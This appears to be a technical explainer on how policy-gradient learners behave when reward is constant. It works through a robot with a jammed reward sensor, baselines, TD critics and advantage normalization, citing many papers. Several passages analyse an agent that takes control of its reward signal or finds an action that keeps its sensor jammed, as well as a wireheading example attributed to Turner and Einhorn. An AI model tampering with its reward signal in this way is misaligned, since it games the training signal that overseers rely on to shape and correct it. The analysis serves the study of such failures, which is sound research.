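The step size matters so much because it controls how quickly repeating one action makes the others unlikely. While the robot keeps sweeping, 1/(1 − p) grows by about 2αR per update, so the probability of waiting falls roughly as 1/(2αRt). The chance of t sweeps in a row then falls roughly as t^(−1/(2αR)). With R = 1, the exponent is −5 at α = 0.1 and −1/2 at α = 1. The chance goes to zero as t grows in both cases, so every run eventually ends, but very long runs are common with the larger step size.

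### Two rules that lock in

An average update of zero is not enough to keep a policy changing. Two other learning rules also have an average update of zero under constant reward, and both end with the robot repeating one action for ever.

The natural policy gradient divides the update by the Fisher information, so that a step of a given size changes the policy's behaviour by a similar amount wherever the policy stands. For the robot this gives

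Δx = +αR/p after sweeping

Δx = −αR/(1 − p) after waiting

At p = 0.9 the steps are +0.11 and −1.00, and their average is again zero. But a sweep now raises x by at least αR, even when the robot is already almost certain to sweep. Each consecutive sweep therefore cuts the odds of waiting by at least 9.5% (a factor of e⁻⁰·¹). The chances of waiting at each later step of an unbroken run of sweeps have a finite sum, so there is a positive probability that the robot never waits again.

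*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that with positive rewards, the natural policy gradient can converge to any action, including the worst. The proof considers a single action and uses only that action's reward, so it also covers constant reward. For a robot that starts at p = 0.9, the paper's bound gives a probability of at least 29% that it sweeps at every step.

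With two actions and a constant positive reward, the robot is certain to lock onto one of them eventually. At any step, one action has a probability of at least 0.5. By the same bound, the robot takes that action at every later step with a probability of at least 1 in 63,000, whatever happened before. The bound is crude, but it holds at every step, and an event that always has at least some fixed chance of starting will eventually start with probability 1.

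Mei and colleagues introduce the committal rate, a number that separates update rules that can lock in from plain softmax REINFORCE. It measures how quickly a policy concentrates on one action when the learner is given that action at every step, whatever its policy would have chosen. The rate, κ, is the supremum of the exponents k for which the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵏ. It is 1 for plain softmax policy gradient and infinite for the natural policy gradient, where the other actions' probability shrinks exponentially. The same paper shows that scaling every gradient to a fixed length also makes the rate infinite.

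The threshold is 1 because the sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, while the sum of 1/tᵏ is finite for any k above 1. If a worse action has a committal rate above 1, the learner has a positive probability of choosing it forever. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, so the small chances of choosing the other action add up to infinity, which is enough for it to be chosen again. A low rate doesn't guarantee that a rule learns anything, since a rule that never updates has a committal rate of zero.

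The sign of the advantage matters for the natural policy gradient in a way it did not for plain REINFORCE. If the baseline exceeds every reward, each update lowers the probability of the action just taken. Mei and colleagues note that the policy then keeps changing forever without the probability of any action approaching 1.

The other rule, linear reward-inaction, changes the probability itself instead of a logit. Psychologists used it to model animals choosing between two responses, on the assumption that a reward strengthens the response that earned it and that a missing reward has no effect. With the sensor jammed at 1, every response earns a reward:

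p ← p + αR(1 − p) after sweeping

p ← p − αRp after waiting

At p = 0.9, sweeping raises p by 0.01 and waiting lowers it by 0.09. The robot then locks onto each action with a probability equal to that action's starting probability. The proof is short:

1. The average change in p is p × αR(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αRp = 0, so p is a martingale.
2. Unlike x, p cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, and a bounded martingale converges with probability 1.
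3. If p converged to a value strictly between 0 and 1, its steps would not shrink to zero. The limit must therefore be 0 or 1.
4. The average of p stays at its starting value throughout, and so does the average of its limit. For a quantity that is always 0 or 1, the average is the probability of 1.

A robot that starts at p = 0.9 therefore ends up always sweeping in 90% of runs and always waiting in the other 10%. Norman's *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers* (1968) proves this in a more general setting, in which each response earns its reward only some of the time. It also derives the average number of times the learner switches between responses before it locks in. For equal rewards that always arrive, this average is 2(1 − θ)p(1 − p)/θ², where the learning rate θ corresponds to αR. With p = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, it is about 16.

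Norman's results also show that lowering the learning rate has a very different effect when reward is constant. If one response is better, a smaller learning rate makes the learner very unlikely to lock onto the worse one. If both are equally good, as they are under constant reward, a smaller learning rate only delays the lock-in, and the probability of locking onto each response still equals its starting probability.

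| Rule | p after sweeping | p after waiting | Long run under constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax REINFORCE | 0.902 | 0.883 | Swings between the two actions without end |
| Natural policy gradient | 0.910 | 0.768 | Locks onto one action |
| Linear reward-inaction | 0.910 | 0.810 | Locks onto sweeping in 90% of runs, waiting in 10% |

All three rows start from p = 0.9 with α = 0.1 and R = 1. The three rules have the same average update, but two of them make the policy settle permanently on an action by chance.

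Mei and colleagues point out that researchers often interpret PPO, a widely used method, as a form of natural policy gradient. They offer lock-in as one reason why practical algorithms give such different results with different random seeds. This explanation is plausible, but their theorems cover the exact natural gradient, without PPO's clip or learned critic.

### A constant on top of a real task

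Experiments rarely use a constant reward, but many use a nearly constant one or a baseline that is far too low. Both are equivalent to adding a constant to the rewards of a real task. The constant causes the random walk, while the differences between rewards cause a steady drift. The outcome depends on which moves the policy faster.

Chung and colleagues tested this with two actions that earn 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline turns the rewards into 2 and 1, so every update raises the probability of the sampled action. They trained by natural policy gradient, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that ended on the worse action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. They also prove that any fixed negative baseline leaves a positive probability of ending on the worse action, while any fixed baseline strictly between 0 and 1 leads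 to the better one.

Chung and colleagues tested whether a bad baseline does more than add variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines the same distance above and below the minimum-variance value give equally noisy updates. They compared two such baselines, 0.5 above and 0.5 below that value, on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, again with natural policy gradient. The starting policy gave the best action a probability of about 0.6% and the worst about 88%.

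With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. With the lower one, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the action worth 0.7, as did some runs with the minimum-variance baseline. Using the policy's current average reward as the baseline led every run to the best action, though slowly. The higher and lower baselines gave updates with equal variance but led to different outcomes, which is good evidence that the direction of the updates matters, not just their noise.

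The effect is weaker for plain policy gradient. Chung and colleagues prove that with two actions, it converges in probability to the better action whatever the baseline. In their three-action test from a uniform start, every run found the best action by the end except some with the lower baseline. In a maze of four rooms, shifting the baseline up or down by fixed amounts that gave equal variance made little difference to plain policy gradient. With REINFORCE and constant baselines in the same maze, however, lower baselines made the policy deterministic sooner and more often left it stuck on a worse goal, as expected.

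The proposed remedy is to sample actions from a separate policy, so that the policy being trained no longer chooses its own data. If the separate policy gives every action enough probability, and importance weights correct for the difference between the two policies, natural policy gradient converges to the best action with any bounded baseline. The minimum probability may shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√t. This guarantee requires a unique best action, so it doesn't apply when the reward is constant.

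Overcommitment also happens in tasks where rewards vary considerably. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, trained agents in a small two-dimensional world with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 10. They drew 800 step sizes at random and ran each for up to 2,000 updates. Just above the best step size, the chance of finding a good policy fell sharply. In the failed runs, the policies became nearly deterministic and stayed on a plateau. They found a similar drop with PPO. The experiments do not isolate the effect of a constant reward, but they show that a policy can stop exploring for a long time while better rewards remain available.

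Near-ties between actions cause a related problem. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) studied a case with two almost equally good actions among many bad ones. While the policy is abandoning the bad actions, it puts nearly all its probability on one of the two good ones, more or less at random. If that is the slightly worse one, the policy can take extremely long to switch. Avoiding this requires a step size roughly as small as the square of the gap between their mean rewards. Lattimore's continuous-time model removes the randomness of sampling actions and keeps only the noise in the rewards, so the policy would not change at all under a noiseless constant reward.

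Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) describes a test with ten actions whose average rewards lie around 4 instead of around 0. The differences between the actions stay the same, and the shift has no effect on REINFORCE with a running-average baseline, but REINFORCE performs much worse without one.

Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), give an example in which the reward is closer to constant. Two actions earn a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.96 and 0.94, and otherwise earn nothing. Without a baseline, the probability of choosing the better action fluctuates erratically and does not reliably approach 1. Nearly every action earns a 1, so nearly every update makes the latest action more likely. A very small step size would fix this but make learning very slow. Subtracting the running average of past rewards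 gives reliable convergence at a reasonable speed.

The baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. At p = 0.5 without a baseline, the average gradient in x is 0.25 × (0.96 − 0.94) = 0.005, while its standard deviation is about 0.49. The total drift grows in proportion to the number of updates and the noise only in proportion to its square root, so the drift takes about 9,500 updates to match the noise. With a baseline of 0.95, the average gradient is still 0.005, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.11, and the drift matches the noise after about 470 updates.

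## How a learned baseline drives advantages to zero

In Van Roy's example with nearly constant reward, subtracting the average of past rewards made learning reliable. If the reward is exactly constant, the same baseline eventually stops the updates. By then, the policy has usually changed from what it was when the reward became constant.

The idea of comparing rewards with a learned expectation is older than REINFORCE. Sutton developed it as "reinforcement comparison" in his 1984 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward of 5 is better than expected if earlier rewards averaged 4, but worse than expected if they averaged 6.

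### The advantages have a finite sum

Suppose the robot's sensor is stuck at R and a running-average baseline b starts at zero. Each update closes a fraction β of the gap between b and R, so after t updates the advantage is

R − b = R(1 − β)ᵗ

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the advantages are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they fall below 0.01 after 44 updates. They sum to R/β = 10, because each update raises the baseline b by β times the advantage, and b rises by R in total. If the baseline starts at b₀ instead of zero, the sum is (R − b₀)/β.

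With both logits stored, one update moves x, the log-odds of sweeping, by at most 2α times the advantage. Because the advantages have a finite sum, x can move at most 2αR/β in total, which is 2 for α = 0.1. The policy therefore settles, with x converging in every possible run. Without a baseline, x could never converge because its steps did not shrink.

The place where x settles is random. The updates still average to zero, so the average final x equals the starting value, but the variances of the individual steps add up. For a policy that does not move far, the total is approximately

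variance of final x ≈ (2α)² × p(1 − p) × R² / (1 − (1 − β)²)

At p = 0.5 this variance is 0.04 × 0.25 × 5.26, or about 0.053, which gives a standard deviation of 0.23. A robot that swept half the time when the sensor jammed will typically end up sweeping between 44% and 56% of the time. Even if it happens to sweep at every update, p rises only to about 0.69. The first 22 updates account for 99% of the variance.

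A slower baseline gives the policy more time to drift. With β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the log-odds is about 0.7, which corresponds to p between roughly 0.33 and 0.67.

Some programs use the plain average of all past rewards as the baseline. If the reward has been constant from the beginning, this average equals it after one observation, and every later advantage is zero. But if the reward changes after n observations, a fraction n/(n + t) of the gap remains after t more. These advantages have an infinite sum, but the sum of their squares is finite. This keeps the total variance finite, so the policy still settles with probability 1. However, the spread of its final position grows with the square root of n. Suppose the robot sweeps with probability 0.8 and has averaged a reward of 0.8 over 1,000 updates when the sensor jams at 1. The standard deviation of the final x is then about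 0.5, compared with 0.04 for a running average with β = 0.1.

### A critic trained on TD errors

In a long task, a critic cannot wait for the complete return before it learns. It usually learns from the TD error, the reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state, minus the predicted value of the present one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The critic adds βδ to V(s), and many policy-gradient methods also use δ as the advantage. Suppose the robot returns to the same state whatever it does. Then V(s′) and V(s) are the same number V, and

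δ = r − (1 − γ)V

The error is zero when V = r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for r = 1 and γ = 0.99. An update raises V by βδ, and this lowers the next error by β(1 − γ)δ. Starting from V = 0, the error after t updates is therefore

δ = r × (1 − β(1 − γ))ᵗ

With β = 0.1, the error shrinks by only 0.1% per update and takes 693 updates to halve. The critic is slow because its target includes its own prediction, so the target rises along with V and stays just ahead of it. The sum again follows from the distance that V has to cover. It climbs to r/(1 − γ) in steps of βδ, so the errors add up to

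r / (β(1 − γ)) = 1 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000

This is 100 times the total for the running average. For a robot that starts at p = 0.5 with α = 0.1, the standard deviation of the final x is roughly 2 instead of 0.23. Within one standard deviation, p ranges from about 0.12 to 0.88. The critic eventually stops the policy from changing, but by then the robot may have a strong preference that didn't come from any difference in reward.

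If the critic were trained on complete returns, the advantages would start at 100 instead of 1 and shrink by 10% per update, but they would still add up to 1,000. The policy would wander even further, because a few large random steps add more variance than many small ones with the same sum.

### When the reward jumps

An agent that takes control of its reward signal halfway through training already has a critic that predicts the old rewards. If the robot was earning 0.8 per step on average, a running-average baseline starts 0.2 too low when the sensor jams at 1. With a step size of 0.1, the advantages after the jump add up to 0.2/0.1 = 2. For a TD critic in the recurring state, V has to climb from 80 to 100, so the errors add up to 20/0.1 = 200.

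While the critic underestimates the return, every advantage is positive, so every update is committal and reinforces whatever the robot has just done. If it happens to spin in circles, it becomes more likely to do so again. These effects cancel out across many runs, but a single robot keeps the habits it picked up during this period.

A large enough jump in reward can overwhelm any learned baseline, because the baseline changes only after the first new reward has arrived. The reward in AIXIjs is so large that this first update alone would make a plain REINFORCE policy nearly deterministic.

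A baseline that starts too high reverses the sign of every update. Most updates move the policy towards even odds, but occasional large ones move it back towards the more likely action. The average update is still zero, and the variance is the same as for a baseline that is too low by the same amount, so the final spread in x is about the same.

The direction of the baseline's error matters much more if the update rule is biased. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, studied a rule that adds the advantage to the sampled action's logit and leaves the other logits alone. With an exact baseline, its average is the usual gradient. With a wrong baseline and a constant reward k, the average change in x is

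α × (k − b) × (2p − 1)

Setting b too low pushes the robot further towards whichever action it already prefers, while setting it too high pushes p towards 0.5. Garg and his colleagues tested both rules on three actions with average rewards of 1, 2 and 3, starting the baseline at either +4 or −4. The high baseline greatly helped their rule escape from a policy concentrated on a bad action, and the low one made it worse than the ordinary rule. The baseline's starting value affected the ordinary rule less.

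They also observed a critic lagging behind a change in the task. In MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, they swapped the left and right controls after 100,000 steps. The critic had learned to predict a return of about −200, but actual returns suddenly fell well below that. With their rule, the policy became more random right after the swap and the agent recovered, whereas agents using the ordinary rule with the settings that had worked best before the swap never did. If reward instead jumped to its maximum, the critic would predict too little, and their rule would make the policy less random.

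### Why a real critic keeps some error

The calculations so far assume that the critic eventually becomes exact, but real critics often remain wrong. An error that is the same for every action adds noise to the updates without changing their average, but one that differs between actions pushes the policy toward particular actions, even though the reward is constant.

Rarely visited states cause TD errors that differ between actions. Suppose the sensor is jammed at 1 and γ = 0.99, so every state has a true value of 100. The robot can go to the kitchen, which it often visits and the critic correctly values at 100, or to the cellar, which it rarely visits and the critic still values at 80. The TD error for choosing the kitchen is higher by 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. At p = 0.5, the expected gradient towards the kitchen is 0.25 × 19.8, or about 5, which is about 20 times the gradient towards sweeping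 with the working sensor at the same p.

This error also tends to persist, because the more the robot avoids the cellar, the less often the critic can correct its estimate. If the critic had valued the cellar at 120, the robot would have gone there more often and the estimate would have fallen. Underestimates of unfamiliar states therefore last longer than overestimates, and the robot can settle into visiting familiar places even though every place gives the same reward.

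Fixed-length episodes cause another error if the critic's input doesn't indicate how much time is left. In a shift of 100 steps with a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, the return is 100 at the first step and 1 at the last. A critic trained on complete returns, with no input that includes or reveals the time, can at best predict the average, 50.5. Actions near the start of the shift then get advantages of almost +50 and those near the end almost −50, however long training lasts. The expected gradient is still zero because the advantage at any given step is the same for both actions. But the squared advantages keep adding up, so the policy never settles. The critic still removes about three quarters of the variance that the robot would have without a baseline.

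A TD critic produces different advantages in the same shift. Its TD errors must average to zero, which happens when V = 100. Each of the first 99 actions then has a TD error of 1 + 100 − 100 = 1, the same advantage as with no baseline. The last action has a TD error of 1 − 100 = −99.

If the critic's input includes the robot's location but not the time, even the average update can be wrong. The critic learns high values for places that the robot usually visits early in its shift, when many rewards are still to come. Returning to one of these places then produces a positive TD error, although it does not lengthen the shift. Adding the remaining time to the input removes the problem.

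If every state has the same value, even a limited critic network can represent it, because the critic needs only one number and any network with an adjustable constant in its output can produce that. Learning this number can still be difficult when the policy and the critic share layers. The critic's updates then change the policy, even if every advantage is zero, and the policy's updates disturb the critic's predictions.

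Deep critics can also introduce errors of their own. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) found that when agents were trained with far more gradient updates than collected samples, their value estimates became much too high, even on their own training data. The paper links this to overestimated values for actions missing from the data, which the optimizer's momentum amplified. *MAD-TD* (2024) identifies a related weakness in agents that learn from stored experience. The critic's targets use actions that the current policy would take, but the stored data may not contain those actions, so a low error on the data does not guarantee a low error on them. Both papers study critics that predict a value for each action, so their errors can favour one action over another, whereas a critic used only as a baseline predicts one value per state.

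In floating-point arithmetic, a critic stops slightly short of the exact value, however long it trains. Near 100, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.0000076 apart, and adding less than half that amount has no effect. With β = 0.1, a TD error of up to about 0.00004 can therefore persist. This error is negligible unless a later step enlarges it, as advantage normalization can when such errors vary within a batch.

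### Less aggressive updates

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2022) shows that variance reduction cannot explain why a baseline helps the natural policy gradient. With the policy's true average reward as the baseline, the method converges to the best action with probability 1 instead of sometimes converging to a worse one. Yet the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, because the steps for rare actions become arbitrarily large as the policy approaches certainty.

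Mei and colleagues explain the difference by the committal rate, which the baseline lowers from infinity to 1, low enough to rule out lock-in. Suppose the policy draws a mediocre action a many times in a row:

1. The average reward approaches the reward of a as the policy concentrates on a. For rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage of a is at most 1 − π(a), so the updates shrink along with the probability of the other actions.
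2. The logit of a therefore grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of draws, and the other actions' probability shrinks no faster than 1/t. The learner is then certain to try another action eventually.
3. When it draws a better action, the average reward rises. Once the baseline exceeds the reward of a, each further draw of a makes a less likely.

The guarantee of convergence does not limit how long convergence takes, however. One of the paper's simulations had 20 actions, very noisy rewards and a starting policy that gave 88% of its probability to the second-best action. The policy stayed near that action for about 8 million updates before it moved to the best one.

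Chung and colleagues give another reason why the average reward is a good baseline. As a policy improves, its score becomes small for well-rewarded actions, which typically puts the average reward above the minimum-variance baseline. A critic therefore provides a somewhat optimistic baseline, which discourages early commitment.

Under a constant reward, the true average equals every reward, so the natural policy gradient stops at once. Mei and colleagues leave open what happens when the learner has to estimate the baseline, but for the jammed sensor the answer is easy to calculate. With an advantage A, the robot moves x by αA/p with probability p and by αA/(1 − p) in the other direction with probability 1 − p. The average distance is

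p × αA/p + (1 − p) × αA/(1 − p) = 2αA

With a running-average baseline that starts at zero, the advantages add up to R/β, so the expected total distance x moves is 2αR/β, or 2 for R = 1 and α = β = 0.1. Because this expectation is finite, x converges to a finite value with probability 1, so both actions remain possible, whereas the same rule without a baseline was certain to lock onto one action.

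### A separate baseline for each action

In their essay on mode collapse, Turner and Einhorn criticize ordinary baselines for allowing one kind of reward to produce unlimited updates. In their example, a language model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The critic always predicts the latest reward (β = 1), and the advantage is added to the logit of the chosen word. After "wedding", the critic predicts 1, so "party" has an advantage of −0.5 and lowers the prediction to 0.5. The next "wedding" has an advantage of +0.5. This cycle can repeat forever, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 1.

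They propose to subtract a prediction for the chosen action, Q(s, a), instead of one for the state:

advantage = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

This is called the action-conditioned TD error. Choosing "wedding" now has an advantage of 1 the first time and zero afterwards, while choosing "party" has an advantage of 0.5 the first time and then zero. The policy stops changing when the probability of "wedding" is 62%. If the baseline uses a smaller step size β, the advantages of an action with reward R still add up to R/β, by the same argument as for the running average. The action's logit can therefore rise by at most αR/β, however often the learner chooses it.

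If all rewards are equal, every logit eventually rises by the same amount, so the policy returns to where it started once the learner has tried every action often enough. Suppose an untrained robot sweeps with probability p = 0.5, Q starts at zero and α = β. While the sensor works, only sweeping earns a reward, so its logit gains 1 and p rises to 0.73. After the sensor jams at 1, sweeping has no advantage because Q already predicts its reward, but waiting earns more than Q predicts. The logit of waiting therefore also gains 1, and p falls back to 0.5, which erases what the robot learned from the task.

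In Turner and Einhorn's example, the policy returns exactly to its starting point because the update adds the advantage only to the chosen logit. The ordinary score-based update moves x in proportion to 1 − p after sweeping and to p after waiting, so equal advantages cancel only when p = 0.5. For example, if a robot starts with p = 0.8, an untrained Q, β = 1 and α = 0.1, p is about 0.78 after it has tried both actions.

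By design, the proposed baseline depends on the sampled action, which violates Williams's condition. The average update therefore no longer follows the gradient of expected reward, so the policy may not converge to the best action. With rewards of 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies, the policy ends up choosing pizza 27% of the time and cookies 73% of the time.

Bounded reinforcement can still make one action almost certain. In the example where the reward is 10 for pizza and 100 for wireheading, Turner and Einhorn put the final probability of wireheading at about 99.98%. But under their own rule, the logits end up at least 90 apart, so the probability of pizza is below 1 in 10³⁹. The protection therefore depends heavily on the scale of the rewards.

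The experiment gave mixed results. A tiny transformer played an iterated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with payoffs that made it best to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO quickly learned to alternate almost every time. With the new baseline, the model at first alternated over 90% of the time, averaged across ten trials, but this fell to around 70% over 10,000 epochs. The policy seemed to drift towards either the predicted softmax over returns or a uniform choice, and a test with other payoffs suggested it was the uniform choice. The results also varied with details such as whether the program normalized the advantages. A planned comparison on text adventure games failed because the models could not learn to play.

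In the comments, a reader replied that Turner and Einhorn had blamed the wrong part of the algorithm. The reader argued that the advantage is well defined and that only its estimate oscillates, because the critic's learning rate is constant. On this view, the real problem is too little exploration, and the oscillation does not cause the collapse onto one action. Turner answered that the action-conditioned version converges even with a constant learning rate.

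Both have a point. With an exact critic, "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5(1 − p) and "party" has one of −0.5p, where p is the probability of "wedding". Both updates favour "wedding", so the policy collapses without oscillation. But the action-conditioned baseline does stop the collapse in this example, because it removes the advantages that remain when the critic is exact. The reader and Turner also disagree about whether that is desirable. The reader wanted a learner to choose the best action nearly always once it knows which one that is. Turner regards reward as a force that shapes the network, and sees no need for one kind of event to keep shaping it forever.

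### A fixed TD error

A critic can absorb a constant reward because a higher prediction means a lower TD error. This fails if something holds the TD error above zero. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) models addictive drugs this way. Bursts of dopamine in the brain resemble TD errors, and cocaine raises dopamine directly. Redish assumes that the TD error after a dose can never fall below a positive constant D. If the drug only added D to the TD error, it would act like extra reward, and the critic would settle at (r + D)/(1 − γ). With the minimum, each dose raises the predicted value by at least βD, without limit. If every action led to such a dose, a policy that used this TD error as its advantage would keep moving forever, like REINFORCE without a baseline.

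Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in the brain grow without bound, and later tests only partly supported his model. Animals normally do not learn that a new cue predicts a reward if an old cue already predicts it, since the TD error is then zero. The model implies that this effect, called blocking, should not occur with drugs, but according to his later review, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), a 2007 experiment found blocking with a drug. In a 2014 experiment, most rats showed blocking with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to the drug did not.

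## How normalization and Adam enlarge small advantages

Even after a critic has learned a constant reward, it makes small errors because of rounding, unfamiliar states or missing information about time. In most PPO programs, errors of a few millionths can matter because updates do not stay proportional to advantages. The program first rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, then passes the gradient to an optimizer, usually Adam, which rescales it again.

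### The normalization formula

With s for the standard deviation of the advantages in a batch, the full formula for advantage normalization is:

normalized advantage = (A − mean) / (s + ε)

The constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (Byun and Perrault, 2024) lists four popular libraries that normalize by default, including Stable Baselines3 and TRL.

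If the advantages in a batch are equal, both A − mean and s are zero, so every normalized advantage is 0/(0 + ε) = 0. Normalization can therefore stop changes to the policy sooner than a critic alone would. Just after the robot's sensor jams at 1, the critic still predicts 0.8, so every advantage is 0.2. Without normalization, the policy would drift randomly until the critic learned to predict 1. Normalization subtracts the mean, 0.2, from every advantage, so the policy stops changing immediately.

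If the advantages differ at all, the division stretches them until their spread is s/(s + ε). For ε = 10⁻⁸ this gives:

| Raw spread | Spread after normalization |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 |

So ε matters only when the spread is close to 10⁻⁸ or smaller. A critic that predicts values near 100 has much larger rounding steps, about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. If its prediction is one step higher for half of the batch, the raw spread is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, and normalization enlarges it to more than 99% of full size.

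Rounding can affect even a batch of identical advantages. Adding ten copies of 0.1 one after another in single precision gives 1.0000001, so the computed mean is slightly too high. Each advantage is about 7 × 10⁻⁹ below that mean, and its normalized value is about −0.4 instead of 0. Many libraries add numbers in a different order or with more precision, which can avoid this error.

When there are two actions, normalization makes the size of the difference between their returns almost irrelevant. If the returns differ by d and the robot takes the better action with probability p, the standard deviation is d × √(p(1 − p)). The expected gradient in x is p(1 − p) × d before normalization. In a large batch, normalization changes it to

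p(1 − p) × d / (d × √(p(1 − p))) = √(p(1 − p))

Normalization cancels the difference d between the rewards for sweeping and waiting. At p = 0.5, a working sensor that gives 1 for sweeping and 0 for waiting produces a normalized gradient of 0.5, while a spurious difference of one millionth produces 0.49.

The square root also speeds up the last stage of learning. In the earlier example, where action A kept the sensor jammed and action B freed it, the probability of A took about 10,000 updates to reach 0.999 and another 90,000 to reach 0.9999. With normalization and batches large enough to include B regularly, it takes about 630 updates and another 1,400. An agent that has found a way to keep its reward constant therefore settles on it much faster.

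With smaller batches, the policy changes in sudden jumps. At p = 0.999, many batches of 1,000 contain no B, so all their normalized advantages are zero. If a batch contains exactly one B, that sample gets an advantage of about −32, while each A gets about +0.03.

### How amplified errors move a policy

Suppose the sensor is jammed and the critic is nearly exact, with tiny errors that vary at random from sample to sample, whatever the robot does. These errors favour neither action, so the average update is still about zero. After normalization, however, they have a standard deviation of about 1. With both logits stored and N samples in the batch, the variance of the change in x is then roughly

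(2α)² × p(1 − p) / N

This is the same variance as for REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1 and no baseline. The critic had almost eliminated the random walk, but normalization restores it to full size. The walk also doesn't stop, because normalization restores the spread of the advantages in every batch, so their sum is no longer finite.

Critic errors that are the same for every action in a state have a similar effect, but TD errors can favour particular actions. Suppose the critic values the kitchen at 100 and the cellar at 99.9999, although their true values are equal. Without normalization, the expected gradient towards the kitchen is about 0.000025 at p = 0.5. If the batch consists only of this choice, normalization raises the gradient to about 0.5, which is about 20,000 times as large. Since the error always favours the kitchen, the robot's policy drifts steadily towards it as long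 as the error persists. In a batch that includes other choices, the drift depends on how large this error is compared with the other errors.

Subtracting the mean can also reverse the sign of an advantage. If reward has jumped and the critic still underestimates it, the advantages might be +1 in one room and +3 in another. When both rooms are equally common in the batch, normalization turns these into −1 and +1. The update then makes the actions taken in the first room less likely, although their original advantages were positive.

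Byun and Perrault measured how often normalization changes the sign of an advantage in ordinary tasks. Signs often changed for more than 5% of samples in two Atari games, and usually for more than 10% in two simulated walking tasks. They treat these changes as noise, which seems too harsh for large batches. In a large batch, the mean hardly depends on any one sampled action, so by Williams's theorem, subtracting it leaves the average update almost unchanged. When the reward is constant, making the sampled action more likely is no more justified than making it less likely.

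PPO's clip partly protects against amplified errors, because samples past the limit stop contributing to the gradient. But *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) points out that the clip does not limit the size of a single step. The clip has no effect at the first step on a new batch, and a large step can carry the policy far past the limit.

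They demonstrate this with a policy that chooses a single number. Only numbers between −1.0 and −0.8 earn a meaningful reward, and all others earn random noise. The policy quickly moved towards the rewarding interval and narrowed around it. At about the tenth iteration it began to drift away, and its narrow range of choices made it very unlikely to find the interval again. As a policy of this kind narrows, its score grows for choices far from its mean, so a single unusual sample can move it a long way.

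The clip also resets with every batch, so with a clip range of 0.2, a persistent critic error can raise an action's probability by about 20% per batch, or tenfold in 13 batches, without exceeding the limit. The clip applies to each sample separately, but a neural network shares parameters between states. An update for one state can therefore change the probabilities in another, even if the clip has set the second state's gradient to zero.

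Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, found that the clip's protection can break down in long training runs. The features in the last hidden layer of PPO policies became less varied in five of six Atari games and seven of eight simulated movement tasks. In several tasks the features eventually collapsed, and performance collapsed with them, because the clip had become ineffective and did not prevent it. In a fully collapsed network, the policy gave nearly the same random mixture of actions in every state. The researchers attribute the collapse to the changing data that PPO trains on and do not isolate normalization as a cause. Even so, their results are a reason not to rely on the clip to keep a policy from changing.

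### Training on problems a model can already solve

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested normalization in a setting where reward should become almost constant. They selected 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter language model could already solve and trained the model on them, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A sound training method should bring the average reward close to 1 on such a small set, leaving little more to learn from it.

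Each of the 1,500 training iterations used 1,024 answers, split into four minibatches of 256, and used each answer once. To test the model outside the training set, the researchers also measured its accuracy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, averaged over 32 answers per problem.

They made their changes one at a time. First they replaced PPO's clip with one that limits the absolute change in a token's probability. They then restricted the critic's predictions to the range from 0 to 1, and trained the critic on final rewards instead of targets that included its own predictions. They compared runs with and without advantage normalization only after these changes had made training stable.

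The versions with and without normalization reached a similar training reward, but the one without it did better on the held-out examination. Its advantages stayed within a small, stable range, while the normalized advantages had a large range that grew as the policy approached its best performance. Qi and colleagues argue that advantages should shrink as a policy approaches the optimum, so that the updates barely change it. Dividing by a small standard deviation keeps the advantages from shrinking and turns estimation noise into a strong training signal.

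The growing range is weaker evidence for noise than it may appear, because rare failures would also produce it, even with a perfectly smooth critic. Normalized advantages always have a standard deviation of about 1, so a growing range means a few samples have become more extreme. If a fraction f of answers fail and the critic predicts the same value for every answer, each failure gets a normalized advantage of −√((1 − f)/f). This is −3 when 10% of answers fail and about −10 when 1% do. Some of the amplified signal may therefore have come from real mistakes. The held-out results are better evidence that the extra updates did harm, whatever their source.

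The effect was weaker on a larger set of about 40,300 problems. When the researchers added normalization back to a method that worked well, the advantages again grew during training, but less than on the small set. Leaving normalization out brought only modest gains. They think this is because training had probably not converged, so there were still real differences between answers to learn from. They still recommend leaving normalization out by default.

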